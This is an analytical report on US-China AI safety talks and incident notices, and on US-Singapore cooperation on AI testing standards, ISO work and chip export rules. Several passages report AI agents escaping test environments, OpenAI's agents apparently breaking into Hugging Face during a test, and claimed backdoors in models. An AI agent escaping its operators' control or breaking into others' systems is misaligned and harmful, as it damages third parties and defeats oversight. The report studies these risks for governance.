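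The leaders' meeting was separate from the next session of the dialogue, which the two governments had promised for November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the planned date as 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as planned for that month, so it had apparently not yet taken place. Whether it took place on the 27th remains unconfirmed.

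### What rivals can share

An incident notice is useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an American AI agent escapes from a test and damages a Chinese power company's computers, China has to decide quickly whether the United States attacked it. Xiao warns that a government with little time or information could mistake a technical failure for an attack and retaliate. A notice sent quickly could prevent that, but only if the government receiving it has some reason to believe it.

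Suppose China initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the damage was deliberate. It expects the United States to send a notice 90% of the time after an accident, and to send a false one 60% of the time after an attack. The probability that the damage was deliberate, given a notice, is then:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22%

The notice has helped only slightly. A channel that carried evidence instead of assurances would help much more. If the notice had to include computer records that are hard to fake, so that the United States could send a convincing false notice after only 10% of attacks, the figure would fall to about 5%.

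The United States and China need to agree on what counts as an incident. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would report. If the United States reported every AI agent that left its test environment and China reported only damage to infrastructure, the Americans might send 20 notices, receive one and wrongly conclude that China was hiding incidents. A shared definition would avoid this without requiring either country to reveal how it builds its models.

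Xiao recommends starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She points to what she calls an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know most about how the models work, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. An official who takes an emergency call would need to reach the developer's engineers within minutes to be of much use.

Political division makes cooperation harder. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan says China sees a fight within the American government and doesn't know whom to talk to. She thinks talks on AI safety have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

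Xiao also suggests that the governments list kinds of infrastructure that neither should attack with AI, tell each other about vulnerabilities and compare evaluation methods. A regular working group of technical experts could do much of this. She adds that the experts would need safe places to meet, perhaps in third countries, because researchers now worry that talking to their counterparts could make it harder to travel or work with colleagues abroad.

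### Why joint testing is harder

When two governments jointly test a model's hacking ability, both learn how dangerous it is and can use the results to protect themselves, but rivals may also use the results against each other. A successful test could show a Chinese tester which American software the model can break into. The task itself could reveal a weakness that only the American tester knew about. Even the methods testers use to get the best performance from the model would work just as well for an attacker.

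Rival governments cannot easily check each other's test reports. If Chinese officials report that a new model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks, American officials cannot tell whether the testers used a weaker version of the model or gave it poor instructions. They could repeat the test if they had the model, but a government would be reluctant to give a rival the country's most capable system. Watching the test in person would help a little, though a visitor cannot tell from the screen which model is answering.

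Open-weight models offer a partial solution. American and Chinese testers could download the same file, confirm that their copies are identical and run the same tasks. They could do this with Kimi K3, which CAISI and UK AISI have already tested. But the leading American models are closed, so the test would cover only a Chinese model, and China might reasonably ask for something in return.

The two governments also make accusations about each other's models. CAISI looks for backdoors in foreign adversaries' systems, and Xiao describes a similar case in China, where a vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. A joint test could easily lead to more accusations, with each side publishing the results that embarrass the other.

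In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and create a global alert system after that. The United States and China have instead started with alerts. This is quicker and requires little trust, but it leaves the problem of checking reports for later.

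### Do the talks reduce risk?

Supporters of the talks can point to interests the two countries share. Both want to keep biological weapons away from terrorists and to prevent AI agents from escaping their operators' control. Bessent named both dangers as possible subjects for the dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Either country could warn the other about such a danger with little disadvantage to itself, and the warning could save many lives in both.

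Xiao illustrates why cooperation matters with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems during a test. Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive, told the Security Council that his team tried to use closed American models for defence but was blocked by the models' safeguards, so it used an open Chinese model instead. However, the example is a stronger argument for openness than for official talks, because anyone could download the Chinese model without governments having to communicate.

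Critics who call the dialogue symbolic have a strong case so far. The incident channel was not operating by mid-November, almost two months after its announcement. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He could accept a deal with China and still consistently reject a global one, but he has not said what a deal with China would require of American companies. The *Caixin* article proposes starting with what developers must do before they release a system, which would at least give the two governments a specific obligation to discuss.

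Another objection is that the talks might help China too much. China's trained testers could learn from American methods, and its negotiators could offer safety cooperation in exchange for looser chip controls, which Roytburg reports were among Xi's main requests in September. Bessent himself argues that keeping the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, anything that narrows the lead makes Americans less safe, even if it is meant to protect them.

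Some kinds of exchange risk leaking an advantage far more than others. Sharing a telephone number or a definition of an incident gives away almost nothing. Sharing basic testing methods gives away little more, because Inspect and much of NIST's guidance are already public. American negotiators have good reason to withhold private tasks, details of vulnerabilities and techniques for defeating safeguards, because these would give away much more. The risk is therefore a reason to limit what the two countries exchange, but a weak reason to refuse to set up the channel.

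A channel for reporting AI incidents between governments will reduce risk only if they use it even when doing so is embarrassing. The two sides could begin with a drill in which each reports an invented incident and measures how long the other takes to find a qualified engineer. A real warning would be better evidence that the channel works, especially if a government disclosed harm caused by a model from one of its own country's companies before the other government found out.

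## Whether a small state and a large one reach common standards

The United States and Singapore trust each other far more than the United States and China do, so they should find it easier to agree on how to test AI. Their difference in size may be a bigger obstacle than distrust. The American economy is roughly fifty times as large as Singapore's, and American companies build most of the models that both countries want to test, so common standards could simply be American standards that Singapore has adopted.

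### Five results with one name

Officials use "common standards" to mean at least five different results, some much harder to reach than others. Each would affect the bank with the customer-service chatbot differently.

| Result | What the two countries have | What it means for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | The same definitions | "Robust" means coping with typing errors in both countries |
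| Matched frameworks | A table linking items in the two frameworks | The bank can see where its Singaporean checklist may help with the American framework |
| Shared test method | The same instructions for running and scoring a test | Testers in both countries use the same kinds of questions, errors and marking |
| Mutual recognition | An agreement to accept each other's results | The United States accepts the 94% that a laboratory measured in Singapore |
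| One identical standard | A single document that both adopt | The bank follows one text in both countries |

The table runs roughly from easiest to hardest, but two countries don't have to follow that order. They can recognise each other's results while keeping different tests, if each thinks the other's test is good enough, or adopt the same document word for word without recognising each other's results. If a robustness test costs $50,000 and each country accepts only its own laboratories, the bank pays $100,000 to use the chatbot in both, however similar the tests are. A company that wants to save money should therefore care more about recognition than about identical wording.

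A single standard isn't always the best outcome either. Together, the American and British institutes learned more about o1's hacking skills than either would have alone, because they used different tasks. A common test may also miss some of a small country's needs. If Singapore replaced its own tests with a common one in English, it would know less about how chatbots behave in Malay. The drawback of separate tests is that companies have to go through more of them.

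### What became of the plans of June 2024

The plans in the June 2024 fact sheet covered matched frameworks, cooperation on testing and international standards, but not mutual recognition of test results.

Eight weeks later, ministers meeting in Singapore made some of the plans more specific. NIST and IMDA would explore aligning their guidelines for red-teaming, and scientists from the two safety institutes would meet that September to choose projects, according to *Second U.S. - Singapore Critical and Emerging Technology Dialogue* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). The US National Science Foundation and AI Singapore would explore joint calls for research on responsible AI.

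| Plan in the fact sheet | What had happened by December 2026 | Contribution to common standards |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange information on governance frameworks | NIST and IMDA must have done so to prepare the second crosswalk | Some shared vocabulary |
| Map the frameworks for generative AI | Done in May 2025 | Matched frameworks |
| Explore cooperation on testing, guidelines and benchmarks | One test with the UK in 2024 and guidance from a ten-member network in 2026, but no known test by the two alone | Part of a shared test method |
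| Collaborate on the science of AI safety | A meeting planned for September 2024, but no known two-country project | Unclear |
| Support international standards | A workshop in April 2026 with the American standards body | Training for other countries |
| Cooperate on research | Joint grant calls under discussion in 2024, outcome unclear | Unclear |
| Launch the AI Talent Bridge | Announced in 2024, outcome unclear | None directly |
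| Share lessons with Southeast Asia | The same workshop, and plans for joint training | Possibly shared vocabulary in the region |

The second crosswalk is the only item that the two governments planned together, finished and published as their own work. They have matched their frameworks but have not published common definitions of the thirteen principles, so their shared vocabulary is still incomplete. Through a larger group, they have also agreed on part of a test method.

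The unclear entries may include work that was done but never announced. The scientists could have met as planned and exchanged methods ever since. That would make both institutes better at testing, but it would not give companies a common standard, because they would not have seen the methods.

### Who sets the rules

Daniel Drezner, an American political scientist, has the least encouraging theory for Singapore. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that governments with large internal markets, chiefly the United States and the EU, determine whether global rules work and what they contain. Foreign companies will accept a large market's rules in order to sell there, while companies based there have little need to adapt to other countries' rules.

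This can happen without threats. Suppose adapting to the other country's framework would cost each country's companies $10 million. Easier access to the American market is worth $50 million to Singaporean companies, but easier access to Singapore's is worth only $2 million to American ones. Only Singapore has reason to adapt. Drezner's theory therefore predicts that IMDA will adjust AI Verify to fit NIST's framework and that NIST will change little. It also predicts rival standards when the large powers disagree, with each trying to win over smaller states.

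In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains how a large market's rules can spread without negotiation. Companies outside the EU, for example, often follow EU law everywhere. For this to happen, the market must be large, and its government must be able and willing to enforce strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as European consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to make one version of a product for the whole world.

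Some of these conditions fit AI well. Training a separate model for each country would be very expensive, so a strict rule about training could spread worldwide. A rule about filters would spread less easily, because a developer can switch a filter on for users in one country only. NIST's framework is voluntary and sets no strict requirement, so Bradford's theory gives little reason to expect it to spread to Singapore in this way. The theory gives more reason to expect Singaporean companies to follow the EU's AI Act.

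Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe argue in *Setting International Standards* (2003) and the book *The New Global Rulers* (2011) that influence in ISO and the IEC depends on getting information early and presenting a united position. They found European companies better placed than American ones, because European countries have orderly national systems that feed into the international bodies, while many American standards organisations compete with each other. A small country with one well-organised delegation and a good early draft could therefore have more influence than the size of its market would suggest. On this theory, Singapore should do best where it has already done the testing and can propose the text.

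Singapore could also gain by connecting partners that have weak ties to each other. In *Structural Holes* (1992), the sociologist Ronald Burt argued, about people and companies rather than states, that someone who connects two otherwise separate groups hears things early and can influence what passes between them. If this also applies to states, Singapore should sign agreements with several large partners, map its framework to all of theirs and offer them a way into Southeast Asia.

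These theories can all be partly right. Singapore could adapt its framework to NIST's and still write the first draft of an ISO document that Americans later use.

### Which framework changed

IMDA launched AI Verify eight months before NIST released its framework, so AI Verify is not a copy of it. But American companies had early input. Four of the twelve organisations that IMDA lists as consulted are American: AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google, Meta and Microsoft.

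Singapore seems to have made most of the later adjustments. The May 2025 revision of AI Verify adopted some of NIST's terms, and IMDA's crosswalk table covers all the actions in NIST's profile but leaves out nearly half of AI Verify's own items. There is no public sign that NIST changed any of its items to fit AI Verify.

This supports Drezner's prediction only weakly. The AI Verify Foundation explains the revision as a response to the challenges of generative AI and doesn't mention fitting it to NIST's profile. Even without that profile, IMDA would have needed to update a framework built for loan models and image classifiers. The table may also cover every NIST action because of how it works, since officials who start from each action and accept loose matches will usually find one. If IMDA had only wanted to follow NIST, it could have dropped the items that have no American counterpart.

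The drafts of the 2025 framework would be better evidence than the finished table of whether the Americans prompted the new item on a company's overall AI policy. They probably did if the item appeared only after IMDA had started comparing its text with NIST's. If the item was already there, IMDA may have reached the same conclusion independently.

The White House's order to NIST to revise its framework is a clearer sign of inequality. IMDA may have to redo part of the crosswalk because of an American political argument that doesn't involve Singapore.

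### Singapore's work at ISO and the IEC

Singapore has had more obvious influence on international standards. It proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a document on how to test generative AI systems that take in and produce text, such as chatbots. Work began on 12 September 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

The proposal grew out of work Singapore had already done. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a joint press release with IMDA, traces it to AI Verify, IMDA's guide for testing applications and a trial scheme that connects companies with testers. The proposal's text, in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence* from BSI, the British standards body, also refers to the safety institutes' joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025. Singapore helped run the earlier tests and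 led much of the later work, so it came to ISO with experience that few other delegations had.

In April 2026 Singapore also hosted the plenary meeting of SC 42, the committee that writes ISO and IEC standards for AI. It was the committee's first plenary in Southeast Asia. More than 35 national bodies and 250 experts were due to attend, from countries including the United States, China, the UK and Germany. Each national body has one vote in formal ballots, so Singapore's vote counts as much as that of the United States.

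All this is what Mattli and Büthe's theory would predict, but the result is still modest. EnterpriseSG calls the document the first international standard of its kind, but ISO lists it as a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard and is used for subjects that are still developing. In mid-2026 the project was still at an early stage. A working group had prepared a draft, but other countries could change the text a great deal before publication.

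Even the finished document would leave testers with many choices. According to the proposal, it will describe what a good assessment should cover but will not directly specify "quantitative technical details" such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could test the bank's chatbot with 100 questions and another with 1,000, and both could follow the document. The document also leaves out attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a model's training data. Because it covers only systems that take in text and produce text, it will be of limited use for testing agents.

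The two countries could therefore adopt an identical document and still share only part of a test method. Thirty-five national bodies would argue for a long time about the right number of prompts, which depends on the system. Leaving out numbers avoids that argument and will keep the specification useful for longer, but it will also make results from different countries harder to compare.

It isn't yet clear whether Singapore could win an argument with the United States at ISO. The Americans may have let the proposal through because they liked it or didn't mind it. CAISI's official tasks include helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards, so the two countries could still disagree. If the committee kept Singapore's wording of an important clause despite American opposition, that would be good evidence that expertise can outweigh market size.

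### Links to several partners

Singapore's agreements with the UK, the EU and Australia fit Burt's argument. IMDA has mapped AI Verify to NIST's documents, ISO/IEC 42001 and the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries wrote for developers of advanced AI.

These links require upkeep. AI Verify now has crosswalks to four outside documents, counting NIST's main framework and its generative AI profile separately. If their owners revised each document every two years, IMDA would have to redo two crosswalks a year on average, and all four whenever it changed AI Verify. NIST has less of this work because others supply most of its crosswalks.

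Burt's argument also applies less well to Singapore's largest partners. The United States, the UK and the EU already work together directly, so they don't need Singapore to connect them. Singapore is more useful as a link between them and Southeast Asia.

Singapore influences the region most through the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the region's digital ministers endorsed under Singapore's chairmanship. The guide has the same four parts as Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework: internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations, and communication with the people affected. Singapore also leads ASEAN's working group on AI governance and its work on AI standards for digital trade, according to EnterpriseSG.

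The United States has supported some of this regional work. The *U.S. - Singapore Digital Economic Cooperation Roadmap* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, commits the two governments to helping ASEAN with a roadmap for responsible AI and outlines plans to train the region's officials. In April 2026 the American National Standards Institute, which represents the United States at ISO, helped run a workshop in Singapore to improve ASEAN members' knowledge of AI standards.

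This can give the United States a hearing in a region that might otherwise look to China, and give Singapore neighbours whose guidance resembles its own. But the ASEAN guide is voluntary, and ministers can endorse guidance that few companies read. The number of companies outside Singapore that use the guide or AI Verify would be a better measure of Singapore's influence than the number of committees it leads.

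### The precedent of cybersecurity labels

One of Singapore's national schemes has already led to mutual recognition with other countries and to an international standard. In October 2020 its Cyber Security Agency began issuing labels for internet-connected consumer devices, starting with Wi-Fi routers and smart home hubs. The labels have four levels. The agency relies mainly on the manufacturer's declaration and supporting evidence for the lower two, while the upper two also require testing by an approved laboratory.

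Singapore agreed to mutual recognition of labels with Finland in 2021, Germany in 2022 and South Korea in 2024. Countries can recognise each other's schemes in this way without making them identical. Singapore treats the Finnish label as equivalent to the third level of its own, but the German label as equivalent only to the second, because the German scheme relies more on manufacturers' own declarations. The maker of a smart camera with a German label can therefore get a Singaporean label without repeating the basic checks, but still needs laboratory tests for a higher level.

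Singapore, Finland and Germany could agree more easily because their labelling schemes all drew on the same European standard, ETSI EN 303 645, which, for example, bars manufacturers from giving every device the same default password. Singapore then proposed and helped to write ISO/IEC 27404, an international framework for such schemes. Singapore gained influence by running a scheme early and persuading others to work with it, as Mattli and Büthe would predict. Germany's economy is several times larger than Singapore's, but the two countries still reached an agreement.

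The United States was also interested in mutual recognition. In the July 2024 roadmap, the two governments planned to look for common or equivalent requirements to advance reciprocal certification of their cybersecurity labels. On the same day, in the results of their technology dialogue, they planned a meeting to consider mutual recognition of biotechnology standards. For AI, they wrote only of matching frameworks, aligning guidelines and supporting international standards. Since they were considering mutual recognition in other fields, they evidently chose not to propose it for AI tests.

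### Why AI testing has not gone the same way

Neither country has an official AI safety label for the other to recognise. Their national frameworks don't lead to a certificate, and CAISI's evaluations of frontier models aren't certificates either.

Another laboratory's results are also harder to trust for AI tests. Two laboratories checking whether every router has a different password will almost always get the same answer, but a chatbot's score depends on which questions the testers use. Suppose the bank's chatbot would answer 91% of an unlimited number of questions correctly and the pass mark is 90%. With a fresh set of 1,000 questions, it would fail about 12% of the time by chance. Two equally good laboratories using separate sets would disagree about it around 22% of the time. Under mutual recognition, a state would have to accept passes for systems that its own laboratory might have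 failed.

Models also change quickly. Most updates to a router's software don't change the password rules, but an update to a model can change its answers on every subject. And testers of dangerous capabilities have to keep some of their tasks secret, whereas governments can publish the requirements for a label in full.

Singapore has begun to build a way to identify competent testers, which is one thing recognition would need. In May 2026, Josephine Teo announced a programme to accredit companies that test AI systems, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation has since accredited the first group.

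The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires applicants to show that they can carry out the tests they claim to offer, for example by following IMDA's guide. They also need sound finances, enough staff and a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers the tester's competence within a defined scope, but does not certify that any AI system is safe or cover changes made after a test.

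The foundation mentions no foreign government that accepts this accreditation. The requirement to do business in Singapore could also exclude a good American tester with no plans to work there. In 2023 the two governments planned to explore reciprocal certification of AI professionals, and they could extend this to testing companies.

The two countries could also start by accepting each other's test results while setting their own pass marks. An American customer might accept an accredited Singaporean tester's score of 94% for a chatbot, but still reject the chatbot because the customer requires 97%. This would avoid a second test without requiring either country to lower its standards. The cybersecurity labels started with two kinds of device, and AI testing could start just as narrowly, perhaps by checking whether customer-service chatbots leak personal data.

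There is a reasonable argument against rushing mutual recognition. If the tests are still poor, it would spread poor results further and make both governments reluctant to improve the tests, since each change would require a new negotiation. This argument is strong when applied to frontier models, where the institutes still disagree about how to grade agents, but weaker for simple chatbots, which companies already use widely and test however they like.

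### Chips and data centres in late 2026

In November 2026 the United States used its power over Singapore much more directly. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires exporters to get a licence before they send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the US government sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to places such as China, and it can add other countries to the list. The law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the United Arab Emirates also faces a new licence requirement, with different exceptions.

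The rule also covers rented computing power. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been using them remotely, through data centres in Southeast Asia. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides companies headquartered in China and certain other countries with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule sets this threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. If a data centre won't say enough about its customers, the exporter has to assume that it exceeds the threshold.

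The Commerce Department acted days after reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Megaspeed allegedly passed on more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, but that it denies wrongdoing.

Recipients headquartered in the United States don't need the new licence for these five countries but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier market in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt while Singapore's own data centre companies need licences. Holland & Knight gives the starting date as 19 November, while The Straits Times gives it as 90 days after publication. The difference may be due to a 90-day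 transition period that Katten mentions.

Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to the Americans about "trusted access" for its companies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the two governments were working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*. The Straits Times reported that Singapore's home affairs ministry had repeatedly asked American investigators for help with its own chip cases and received little.

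On 1 December, two weeks after the rule appeared, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told journalists, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres." He praised Singapore's cooperation and said that trustworthy companies would keep their access to American technology. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, he also said that such a standard would have to cover more than where a chip is installed, because someone on the other side of the world may be using it.

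### What the chip rule says about power

The United States could change the terms of Singapore's access to chips within days, and Singapore had no comparable way to respond. This power comes from controlling something others need, and it differs from the market power in Drezner's theory. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe this power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), arguing that states controlling the central points of a network can watch what passes through them or cut others off.

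Good relations gave Singapore limited protection. In December 2025 it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a non-binding agreement on AI supply chains that also covers trusted data centres. The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* lists the other signatories as the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Britain. Singapore is the only one of the seven on the new list of five countries. Its signature may have helped to win Helberg's praise, but it did not prevent the licence requirement.

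American power also has limits. The Straits Times pointed out that the rule could push companies in the region towards Chinese technology when Washington wants them to use American chips, models and governance standards. Singapore's cooperation is useful to the United States because American officials can't easily inspect every data centre in Southeast Asia alone.

The chip rule is not evidence about who sets the standards for testing AI models. Export officials check who is using a chip, which is separate from testing what a model does. A data centre could check all its customers perfectly and still run a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Malay. The rule does not change anything in AI Verify or NIST's framework, or stop the two institutes from testing a model together. No public account suggests that the United States has linked chip licences to Singapore's position on AI testing.

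The rule could still affect Singapore's testers indirectly, by making it harder for local companies to provide the computing power needed to run open-weight models. The testers could instead rent it from an American cloud company in Singapore, but they would then depend on American companies for both the models and the machines.

Helberg's word "shape" could also mean either that Singapore would write the rules for how data centres check their customers, or that it would comply with American rules so well that others copy it. CNA's report is closer to the second meaning, describing an American wish for Singapore to "set an example". Helberg named no document, committee or deadline in the published accounts of his briefing.

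The next version of the chip rule may help show which he meant. The Commerce Department is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the department then gave faster licences to data centres that had passed checks designed in Singapore, Singapore would have shaped a standard the United States relied on. If Singapore only carried out checks the Americans had written, it would be helping enforce an American standard.
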